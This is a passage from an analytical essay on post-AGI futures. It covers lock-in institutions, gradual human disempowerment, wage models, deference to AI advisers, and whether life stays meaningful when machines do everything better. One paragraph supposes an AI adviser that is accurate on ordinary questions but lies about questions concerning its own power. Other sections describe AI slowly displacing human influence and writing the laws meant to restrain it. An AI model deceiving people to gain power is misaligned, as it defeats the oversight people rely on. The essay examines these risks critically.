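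2. **Preserving the record.** Computers can keep many copies of the stored mind, compare them regularly, and repair any copy that differs from the rest.
3. **Staffing the institution.** Copies of tested AI systems could do every job, including police work and soldiering. The institution could check them against the originals and reset any whose goals had drifted.
4. **Defending it.** If the institution already controlled most of the world's economy and weapons, no outsider could overthrow it, and nobody inside would want to.

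The repairs in step 2 are surprisingly powerful. Suppose, with invented figures, that each stored bit has a chance p = 0.001 of flipping in any year. The institution keeps 2m + 1 copies of the file and once a year resets every bit to the value that most copies give. A bit is lost only if at least m + 1 copies of it flip in the same year, and for small p the chance of that is about

C(2m + 1, m + 1) × p^(m + 1),

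where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 3 copies this is about 3 in a million. With 21 copies it is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸. A file of a billion bits could then last a billion years with less than one chance in a billion of losing even a single bit.

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A design fault or a clever hacker might alter all 21 copies at once, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the change. The institution could guard against this by keeping different kinds of copies in distant places, but it couldn't repair a mistake in the first copy.

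Other things could break a lock-in too. It depends on engineers being able to give machines the goals they intend, and if they fail, the lasting goals might be ones nobody chose. Rival powers might keep one another under pressure to change, unless they agreed on a treaty and built machines to enforce it. An alien civilisation might arrive. The stored mind may also change its opinions if it hears new arguments. The institution could reset it after every consultation, but then a mind from the distant past would have to understand each new problem from scratch.

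In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own argument that this century could be the most important in history. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later work with Finnveden and Shulman supplies much of the missing engineering detail, but it can't show that anyone would gain enough power to build an institution capable of lock-in, or would want to.

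If somebody did build it, that decision would matter more than almost any other in history, and later decisions about the same things would have no effect. Bostrom's track hypothesis assumed that the dominant values would stay fixed, and lock-in is one way this could happen. Lock-in needn't cover everything. For example, a lasting ban on abolishing elections would fix one thing in order to leave others open.

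### Why governments and companies listen to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence through a long series of steps that each look sensible. This could happen even if nobody locks in an outcome, humans survive, elections continue, and every machine does what its owner asks.

They start by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but much of their influence comes from the institutions being unable to work without them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. To make money, a company therefore has to sell things people want, and people can pay because other companies need their work.

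Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, so they benefit when people are educated and productive. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders and who have relatives in the crowd. They also need officials and judges to apply the law, and most citizens to obey it without being forced. Even a dictator has to keep some of these people content. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this dependence is weaker in rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

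AI could weaken all these kinds of dependence at once, without anyone planning it. A company that lets machines make its decisions may do better than a rival that insists on human approval. A government that automates its tax office saves money, and one that automates its army may feel safer from its neighbours. As machines produce more of the income, taxes on machines replace taxes on wages, and the government loses a reason to care whether its citizens are skilled or healthy. With automated police, it also has less to fear from a revolt.

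Culture might change in the same way. Harmful ideas have always spread only through living people, which limits how much damage they can do before they run out of believers. If machines could write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive even while it ruined its followers.

The result could be mild or severe. In "relative disempowerment", people grow richer while controlling less and less of what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", machines outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities, even as the economy booms.

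*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a substantial assumption, because millions of people who had lost their jobs but could still vote might well elect a government that stopped the process, and an economy whose customers had lost their incomes might not be able to pay for the next generation of machines.

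The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one since. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians treat them with great respect because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because working people staff the courts, the army and the civil service. No country has run these institutions without people, so nobody knows whether votes alone would be enough. Norway's experience suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it, which gives people a reason to settle the rules early.

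### What would human work be worth?

The argument about disempowerment depends heavily on human work losing its value, and economists disagree about whether it would. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tiny tasks that never change and differ only in how much computing a machine needs to do them. A new job is then a new mixture of old tasks. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain difficulty, and that limit keeps rising. The tasks also depend on one another, just as a restaurant that has cooked its meals still needs somebody to serve them.

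A simplified version shows how this affects wages. Suppose that one machine does as much work as one person on any task it can do at all. Let F be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. If the machines spread out over the tasks they can do and people over the rest, human work stays scarcer than machine work as long as

K/L > F/(1 − F).

As long as the tasks that only humans can do are enough to employ every worker, a worker earns more than a machine. Once there are more workers than those tasks can use, some have to take tasks that machines can also do, and wages fall to what a machine earns.

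| Fraction of tasks machines can do (F) | Machines per worker needed to keep human work scarce |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Wages depend on a race between automation and the building of machines, and the outcome depends on whether there is a hardest human task. If there is, machines can eventually do it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there isn't, and enough very hard tasks always remain, the number of machines can keep up with automation and wages may rise forever. If hard tasks remain but are too few, wages still eventually collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) likewise treats the distribution of task difficulty as the main difference between the scenarios.

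In the simulations that reach full automation, in either five or twenty years, the economy grows about ten times faster than usual while wages collapse. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages fall steeply, then recover once investors have built enough machines.

A hardest task seems likely to me to be the wrong thing to bet against, since human brains are finite.

 

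Korinek and Suh raise the same consideration, but add that a society could decide to keep some jobs for humans even when machines could do them. They call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing. Slowing automation would also help workers, but society would give up more and more output. Either policy would last only as long as people had the power to enforce it.

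Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages but a more pessimistic one about human influence. He assumes that computers can eventually do all useful work, that the supply of computing power grows without limit, and that the computing power needed to replace a given worker settles at a fixed amount above zero. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks. Crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

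Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would slow down everything else. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human. In Fortune's (2026) summary of the idea, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

People who do bottleneck work alongside machines still earn something, because they save computing power that somebody can use elsewhere. If A is the output that one unit of computing produces, and a worker's skill takes c units to replace, the wage settles at

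W = A × c.

In an invented example, if replacing a worker for an hour takes 1,000 units of computing and each unit could produce five cents' worth of goods, the wage is $50 an hour, even if the economy grows a millionfold. People whose work nobody automates earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, because at a higher wage, automating their work would be cheaper. Restrepo still expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI.

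But labour's share of income falls towards zero. If S is the computing power needed to replace all human workers and Q is the amount that computers supply, the share can be no larger than

S / (Q + S).

Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, or about 8 × 10²⁷ for eight billion people. The world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, but he cites an estimate that they might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Human workers would then receive less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call these "striking predictions" about a world with abundant computing. These predictions would not follow without that abundance.

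The assumption that c stops falling is just as important. If engineers kept halving c, the computing needed to replace a worker, wages would keep halving too. Restrepo's model also leaves out limits on the supply of land and minerals. Korinek and Suh find that such limits can lower wages, and a worker earning $50 an hour would struggle to afford food if the demand for land to run machines had driven up food prices.

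If Restrepo is right about wages, workers could be better paid than ever, but they would have little bargaining power. The economy would collapse if half of today's workers went on strike, but in his model even a general strike would eventually have almost no effect on the economy.

### Could people stay in charge anyway?

One reply is that none of this matters if the machines are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people want, because an aligned machine wouldn't take over a company or starve anybody. Kulveit and colleagues answer that alignment to an owner is too narrow. If every company's AI faithfully follows an instruction to increase profits, the companies may still move their money out of goods for people and into whatever pays better.

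A machine could instead represent an individual. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with other machines. These would help people for whom everything happens too fast. They would do less for people who have no rights or bargaining power, however skilled the delegate.

Ownership looks more promising. If people own the machines, they receive the income whether or not they work, and they can tell the machines what to do. But owners can lose ground without being robbed. Suppose that humans and a group of self-managing AI companies start with equal wealth and earn 20 percent a year. The companies reinvest everything, while the humans spend a quarter of their income and so grow 15 percent richer each year. After fifty years, the humans' share of the total is

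1.15⁵⁰ / (1.15⁵⁰ + 1.20⁵⁰) ≈ 0.11.

They are about a thousand times richer than when they started, but they own roughly a ninth of the wealth instead of half. Many people would gladly accept that outcome, but it is a good example of relative disempowerment. The calculation also depends on the law letting companies run themselves, which a government could forbid. Kulveit and colleagues cite a further warning from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

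Many people would own nothing to begin with, so governments would have to give them an income. This would solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. A government that relies on workers' taxes needs their cooperation, but one that gives people money earned by machines can threaten to stop paying them.

Property and income therefore both rest on law, and people might try to use law to keep themselves in charge. They could require human approval for important decisions or forbid machines to own assets. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) explains why the legal system might not stay under human control. Kolt imagines a new company whose founder gives all the work to AI agents. An agent collecting data from websites may obey the law or break it. It may also need to use the law, for example by signing a contract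 for the data and suing if the seller doesn't deliver. AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. If they come to do most of this work, they will help to write and enforce the rules that restrain them.

Kolt thinks people should design AI systems to respect legal rules and values, and hopes that humans and machines could reshape the law together in a way that preserves human agency. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful and expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a rule the more profit it prevents, and a country that keeps its people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

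The replies are stronger together. Broad ownership would give people money to defend their rights in court, and secure voting rights would help them keep what they own. A country would have to establish all this while its government still needed its people, because afterwards the government would have much less reason to agree. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan, though they believe it is still possible to intervene.

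### When the machine knows better

People might also stop deciding things for the innocent reason that machines decide better. Imagine an adviser who is right 99 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, while you are right 70 percent of the time. Suppose that your mistakes are independent of the adviser's. In a thousand questions you could expect these results:

| | You are right | You are wrong |
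|---|---|---|
| **Adviser is right** | 693 | 297 |
| **Adviser is wrong** | 7 | 3 |

You disagree on 304 questions, and the adviser is right about 297 of them. So the chance that the adviser is right when you disagree is

(0.99 × 0.30) / (0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70) = 0.297 / 0.304 ≈ 0.98.

If you always follow the adviser, you will be right on 990 questions, compared with 700 if you always follow your own opinion. Your opinion carries a little information, because when the two of you agree, the chance that you are both right rises to 99.6 percent. But it gives you no reason to overrule the adviser unless you know that you are more reliable on that kind of question.

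The assumption of independence matters very little. If the adviser made mistakes only when you were right, it would still be right in 300 of your 310 disagreements, or about 97 percent. If it made mistakes only when you were also wrong, it would be right in every disagreement.

The figure of 99 percent matters much more, because you would need evidence for it. An adviser can build a record on questions people can check, such as whether a bridge will hold. That record is weaker evidence about questions nobody can check, such as whether a new constitution will still work in a thousand years. Mistakes may also cluster. An adviser that answered 990 ordinary questions correctly and lied about the ten that concerned its own power would also be right 99 percent of the time, and following it on those ten could be a disaster.

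Deferring to machines could also make it harder to stop deferring later. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills that machines are about to take over. If you stop practising and your reliability drops from 70 percent to little better than chance, you will be worse at noticing when the adviser is wrong.

People would still have some decisions to make even with a perfect and honest adviser, because calculation answers questions that already have a right answer, and many choices are about what to aim at. An adviser can tell a town that a new reservoir would supply cheap water and flood a valley. It can't calculate how much the townspeople should care about the valley, unless there are facts about value that they could be wrong about. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. If they do, a wise adviser might know them better too, and people would have reason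 to consult it about their aims as well as their methods.

Other choices have value partly because a particular person makes them. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation, but still has to ask, because predicting consent correctly isn't the same as getting it. Much the same is true of promises, apologies, votes and proposals of marriage. If a machine worked out that you ought to apologise to your sister and sent the message for you, the message might be well written, but you wouldn't have apologised. You could ask the machine for advice about what to say, but you would have to make the apology yourself.

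People could defer to machines and still make these choices, but the choices may have no effect if people are disempowered. A patient's refusal protects her only if the hospital respects it, and a vote on the valley matters only if somebody carries out the result. Machines could also influence people's aims. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. If a machine adviser has spent years making people indifferent to valleys, we can learn little from their vote about what they would have wanted without its influence.

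### Making human judgement the starting point

In 2004, Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for giving human aims to a machine much more intelligent than people. He began with the point that what people ask for may differ from what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should consider his wish for the diamond as well as his words.

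Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone's deeper wishes. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act on the wishes they would then share, and hold back where those wishes conflicted. Nobody would have to write down the correct morality beforehand, and the programmers' opinions would count for no more than anyone else's.

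There might not be much agreement to find. People who start with different religions and tastes might grow further apart as they learned more. The result could also depend on the order in which they learned things, since a person who reads one philosopher at twenty may never be persuaded by another at forty. People would also have trouble checking the machine's answer, because it would describe the opinions of improved people who don't exist, so they would need to trust the machine before they used it.

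Human judgement would have a huge effect under this proposal. The whole future could depend on what people value, even though no living person decided anything. That may satisfy someone who thinks choices matter only when they lead to good results, but anyone who thinks people must actually give consent, rather than have it predicted, will want them to take part.

Human decisions would still affect what happens if humanity undertook a "long reflection", as the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggest. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then spend a long time, possibly centuries, thinking about what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. People would go on with their lives in the meantime, and machines could find evidence and test arguments, but humans would reach the conclusions. As in the earlier calculation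 about the value of waiting, the delay is worthwhile only if people learn something and can still act on it.

The reflection would also need a great deal of control. If one group could send out spacecraft and claim the nearest stars, the others might be afraid to keep reflecting. Somebody would have to prevent this, perhaps for centuries, and Hanson has objected that a world government strong enough to do so would itself be dangerous. Such a government might prolong the reflection to keep its power. The participants would therefore have to decide early who could declare the reflection finished, and how everyone else could remove a government that refused to end it.

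## Would life still be worthwhile if machines did everything better?

Suppose people solve every problem described so far. They survive, they keep control of the machines, and everyone has a comfortable income without working. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls this a "solved world", in which technology and good government have dealt with the practical problems, and he asks what people would live for.

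### What exactly would people lose?

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something for what it leads to. Most people brush their teeth to keep them healthy and go to work to earn wages. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom compares these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, because they hold our lives in shape from the outside. He wonders whether people would turn into "contented pleasure blobs" without them.

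The worry is easiest to state with an example. Suppose you want a birthday cake. Let B be how good the cake is and C what it costs to get it, in effort and money. If only the result matters, you have a reason to bake the cake yourself only when

B(you) − C(you) > B(machine) − C(machine).

If a machine bakes better cakes at almost no cost, this is never true. But you might also value baking the cake yourself. If V is the value of that, you have a reason to bake when

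B(you) − C(you) + V > B(machine) − C(machine).

Suppose your cake is worth 6 and takes 2 in effort, while the machine's cake is worth 9 and takes no effort from you. You should then bake only if V, the added value of doing it yourself, is more than 5. In a solved world, every reason to do something yourself would have to come from V. The worry is that V is usually too small, or that it depends on people believing that their efforts are useful.

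People could still be useful even if machines were better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour away from her clients. Human workers in Restrepo's model keep earning wages for a similar reason. So people would be useless only if machines were also so plentiful that the computing power saved when a person does a task, such as baking a cake, would be negligible.

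Human effort could become pointless even if people still lacked things they wanted. Bostrom points out that two billionaires may each want the biggest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. But if machines build better yachts than either of them could, neither will get one by working harder.

### From losing jobs to losing hobbies

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a leisure culture that teaches them to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. A few jobs might survive because customers want a conscious being to do them. Chace, another reviewer, notes that people would lose these jobs too if conscious machines arrived.

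"Deep redundancy" means that people lose their reasons for effort outside work as well as in it. Tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept, so you wouldn't need to go to the gym. A machine could edit your brain so that you woke up speaking Spanish. Machines could choose your clothes and antiques better than you could, since they could predict your taste perfectly, and they might be more patient parents than you are.

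These examples don't all work equally well. The robots would take away your reason for going to the gym if you go only for your health, but they would make no difference to someone who plays tennis because she likes it. Brain editing would make Spanish lessons pointless, but it would let you talk to people in Spanish, which is presumably why you wanted to learn it. A child may want her own father rather than the best available carer.

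Instrumental reasons depend on there being something worth wanting for its own sake. If you work only to pay for a family trip to the sea, the work is pointless unless the trip is worth taking. If a machine gave you the money, you could take the trip without the work. But people don't separate the two so neatly. A father may be proud of having paid for the trip, and he would lose that pride if a machine provided the money.

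Deep redundancy also requires much more advanced technology than shallow redundancy. Machines could do every job long before anyone could learn Spanish overnight, so many people might face shallow redundancy without ever facing deep redundancy. Hammerton expects some readers to consider deep redundancy a low priority for this reason. Bostrom answers that humanity may soon make important choices about its future, and that an extreme case helps us see what we value, much as a particle accelerator helps physicists see what matter is made of.

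### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom's response has five parts, which The Independent reports as "five rings of defence" against futility.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, because technology could make people feel far better than anyone feels now. He admits that this is "intellectually uninteresting", but he thinks pleasure might be the most important single thing in a solved world, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they experienced it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines walking through the woods at sunrise with all the joy of a first child's birth.

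But someone can feel wonderful and still have a life that few people would want. Chace describes an example that Bostrom takes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A man called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs, and he is still delighted after carving hundreds of thousands of them.

Bostrom therefore adds the texture of experience, meaning what the pleasure is about. People could take pleasure in paintings, proofs and acts of kindness, and with improved brains they could appreciate such things much more deeply. Some religious traditions picture heaven this way, as the loving contemplation of God. Even if machines had made every important discovery, people could still admire discoveries they didn't make, as nearly everyone who admires the theory of relativity does now.

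This is still rather passive, so Bostrom's next defence is activity for its own sake. Dancing is a good example, because dancers usually finish roughly where they started and no machine can help them by getting there faster.

Artificial purpose goes further by giving people a goal. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole, but he decides to try to get it there, and this makes a round of golf possible. Bostrom points out that the goal has to include limits on how to achieve it, or the golfer could carry the ball to each hole and drop it in.

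Some people will want purposes that they haven't simply invented, and Bostrom thinks social and cultural ties can supply them. If Ben wants his sister Anna to sing at his wedding, and Anna cares about what Ben wants, she has a reason to practise however well machines can sing. Traditions can also supply such purposes, because a family that built robots to perform its rituals would no longer be keeping up the tradition.

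Alexander finds some versions of this gimmicky. You could arrange to be miserable unless a friend climbed Everest, which would give your friend an unselfish reason to climb it. If everyone did this only to keep everyone else busy, they would be like two neighbours who try to make a living by washing each other's clothes. But people don't invent most wishes of this kind to keep others busy. A mother wants her son to visit because she misses him, and sending a robot instead would make things worse.

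Bostrom also suspects that there are many "quiet values" that people now mostly overlook, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which we can't see in the daytime because the sun is so bright. It would be strange to spend much time on the shape of your life during a famine, but more reasonable once famines have ended. The idea is attractive, though we can't tell in advance how many of these values there are.

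Whether such lives would be meaningful depends on what meaning requires. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds, in Hammerton's summary, that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. People whose efforts were entirely redundant would fail this test. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough, and develops a theory on which it can be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. However, Metz's test may be easier to pass than it looks, because the son who visits his mother produces something valuable by doing so.

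The worry may also be less universal than it seems. In another review, *Deep Utopia* (2024), the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and thinks this is a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. He complains that Bostrom mostly writes about people like himself, academics in rich Western countries. That seems fair, though even monks who have given up ambition usually still have chores to do.

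### Are chosen obstacles enough?

The idea that people in utopia would play games is older than Bostrom's book. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

- a goal that you can describe without mentioning the game (the ball is in the hole);
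- permitted means of reaching it (hitting the ball with a club);
- rules that forbid more efficient means (carrying the ball);
- players who accept the rules because the rules make the game possible.

Suits imagined a utopia in which machines provide everything people need. A man who loved carpentry could still build a house there, although he could have one instantly if he asked. By Suits's definition he would be playing a game, because he would be choosing an inefficient method for the sake of the activity. Suits thought a life of games might be ideal. But he also described how the people in his utopia might decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game, and persuade themselves that houses built by hand are really better.

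Difficulty that people choose for its own sake can be pointless. Digging a garden with a teaspoon is much harder than digging it with a spade, but no more worthwhile. The rules of golf are arbitrary too, but they create a difficulty that calls for skill, judgement and nerve, and people can keep getting better at it for decades. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that achieving something difficult can be good even if the goal is trivial. This is plausible for a weekend's golf but harder to believe about a whole life of such pursuits, because part of golf's appeal today may be that it is a rest from bringing up children, earning a living and looking after sick relatives.

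Games can also seem hollow because the players can stop whenever they like. A climber in a solved world could call for a machine to carry him to safety. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where nobody can call on such machines. Alexander likes the idea, but asks what should happen if a climber there falls into a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. If a machine rescues him, he was never really in danger, but if none does, a society that could easily save him lets him die for his hobby. People could bind themselves in less drastic ways, though. A cellist can leave her string quartet whenever she wants, but she would let down three other people by doing so.

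Alexander also doubts whether sport would survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could work out from your genes and training plan exactly how much weight you could lift in two years, a weightlifting competition would show little except who had missed the fewest training sessions. This might ruin some professional sports. But most people who run a city marathon already do so knowing that they will finish thousands of places behind the winner.

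### Who could claim an achievement?

People often want to have produced something valuable, as well as to have worked hard at it. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation creates "achievement gaps" by weakening the link between workers and what they produce. They hold that the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person produced it by more than luck, how much effort or commitment it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, places their argument in a wider debate about work and meaning.

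If machines did everything better, an architect who used to spend a year designing a school might instead ask a machine for three designs and choose one in an afternoon. The school may be better than any she could have designed, and she would be as free as before, but it would be much less of an achievement for her because she contributed much less to it. She could try to achieve something in another field, as some portrait painters did when they became photographers, but she would face the same problem there because machines would be better at that work too.

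Discovery is a special case, because only one person or group can be first. In Life & Letters (2026), the philosopher Harvey Lederman recalls growing up believing that making a discovery is one way for a life to go well. He describes how Robert Falcon Scott hauled sledges to the South Pole in January 1912 and found a flag that Roald Amundsen had left there a month earlier. If machines discover everything first, every scientist could end up in Scott's position.

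An essay in Nautilus offers a more cheerful comparison. Early Western scientists believed that God already knew the answers to their questions, and this didn't discourage them. Unlike Scott, who was racing Amundsen, they didn't see their work as a race against God. People might come to think of machines the same way and spend generations trying to understand their discoveries. That would work in a world of shallow redundancy, but if a machine could put the understanding straight into your head, studying would be another game.

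Many philosophers reply that people can find meaning outside work. Danaher himself thinks work is generally bad for people, and that they can find excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary activities. Scripter accepts that there are other sources of meaning, but denies that they can make up for every loss, because people's identities and projects have a history. A violin maker who has spent thirty years learning her craft may enjoy gardening and still have lost something gardening can't replace, just as a new partner can't replace a widower's late wife. This is a good argument about people who live through the change, but it is much weaker for their grandchildren, who will never have built their lives around work.

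In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher considers two ways of living in such a world. In the cyborg utopia, people upgrade themselves with technology to keep up with machines and go on achieving things of practical importance. In the virtual utopia, they stop trying to keep up and devote themselves to games and other activities in which little of practical importance is at stake. "Virtual" is slightly misleading, because chess on a wooden board would count. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, partly because upgraded people might still be stuck in the competitive working lives he wants them to escape. The virtual utopia gives people achievements of another kind, such as winning a tournament, though it doesn't close the achievement gap.

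### Would it matter if none of it were real?

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the classic test of whether we care about anything beyond our own experiences. Imagine that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were floating in a tank. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would believe they were real. Nozick thought we wouldn't plug in, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He also thought the machine would cut us off from any reality deeper than what people can make.

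If Nozick is right, pleasure isn't all that matters, and Bostrom's first defence isn't enough by itself. Nozick's argument counts much less against games. Someone who plays chess on a computer has really played chess and really found any brilliant moves she made, whereas the novelist in the tank hasn't written a novel. A virtual utopia can therefore pass Nozick's test if the players know they are playing and the other players exist.

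Alexander mentions a harder case, in which someone tired of utopia might live as Napoleon for a century in a simulation, with little or no memory of his real life. His difficult decisions and his courage might be genuine, but he would not actually have defeated anyone at Austerlitz.

People's reluctance to plug in may partly be reluctance to leave the lives they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half said they would rather stay. If contact with reality mattered more to people than everything else, nearly all of them would have chosen to leave. But the other half were willing to give up everything they knew for a life they knew nothing about, so contact with reality seems to matter a great deal to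 many people.

### What happened to chess and Go

People still play chess even though computers can beat world champions. According to Nautilus, more people play now than ever, Chess.com has passed 150 million members, and grandmasters use chess programs as coaches.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Many members of a website rarely use it, and the internet would probably have made chess more popular even if computers had played badly. More importantly, hardly anyone ever played chess for a practical purpose, so Deep Blue's victory in 1997 took away few people's reasons for playing. Although chess shows that people will go on playing a game after machines become better at it, it doesn't show that doctors would be content to practise medicine as a game.

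Watchmaking is a better comparison, because watches were useful. Seiko introduced a quartz watch in 1969 that kept time far more accurately than any mechanical watch. The Swiss industry nearly collapsed, but Nautilus describes how it recovered by making elaborate mechanical watches that people admire for their craftsmanship. So a useful trade can survive as something more like an art. Swiss watchmaking survived on a much smaller scale, though, having lost roughly two-thirds of its jobs by the mid-1980s.

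The best evidence about how superhuman machines affect human effort comes from Go, a board game in which players compete for territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, by four games to one. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used another superhuman program to simulate 10,000 ways the game might go, and compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice.

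The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, and then it rose sharply. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that nobody had played before in their records. Their regression gives these average scores for quality, measured against a familiar move from before AlphaGo:

| | Familiar move | Novel move |
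|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman AI | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, players did noticeably worse when they tried something new. Afterwards they did almost as well with novel moves as with familiar ones.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorised the program's moves. About 40 percent of human moves matched the program's first choice, but quality also rose among the other 60 percent. It rose after the twentieth move too, by which point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choices, when a memorised sequence would not have helped. So at least some of the players seem to have learned to think better.

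The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, although the sudden change after 66 flat years makes AI the obvious explanation. But it measures only how well people play, and people can play better while enjoying it less. Lee retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was something he couldn't defeat. Yet he had also said, in a remark Shin and colleagues quote, that AlphaGo made him realise he "must study Go more".

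One player's retirement doesn't tell us much about everyone else. Lee was 36 and had been the best in the world, which very few people ever are. Someone who was the fourth-best player in her local club before AlphaGo was probably still fourth-best afterwards. People who care about being the best at something may therefore lose much more to machines than people who are used to others being better.

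### People who already have money or time

Lottery winners have some of the freedom that everyone would have in a solved world. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and two colleagues interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois lottery and 22 people who hadn't won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their happiness at 4.00 on average and the others at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also reported taking less pleasure than the others in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking to a friend.

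The study is too small to show much. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a far larger one, which followed up more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted for over a decade. But Swedish winners tend to cut down on work only modestly, so we can't learn much from them about life without work. Winning also makes them richer than their neighbours, which couldn't happen to everyone at once.

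Unemployed people have plenty of free time, and on average it does them no good. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of hundreds of studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, compared with 16 percent of people with jobs. The best-known case is Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that many of the men there could hardly say what they had done all day. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before the closure.

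This sounds bad for a world without work, but the villagers were also poor. People who lose their jobs today usually also lose income and respect, and some lost their jobs because they were already ill or unhappy. One finding helps to separate these causes. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no more to do than before. They were no longer expected to have a job. In a solved world nobody would be, so that part of the misery would probably disappear.

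Ruan lists structured time and social connection among the things that work provides besides pay, and people might lose these even if nobody looked down on them for not working. A pensioner can join a club that other pensioners have kept going for years, but if a whole society stopped working at once, it would have to organise most of this structure and social contact from scratch.

### Would people still want one another's company?

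Two essays from the last week of October 2026 disagree about how well people would manage. Chapman expects some meanings to fade and others to grow stronger, as they always have. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many others enjoy their coworkers' company but find the tasks tedious. He suggests that after a good outcome, people could have the companionship without the tedium by living in a greatly improved version of a village.

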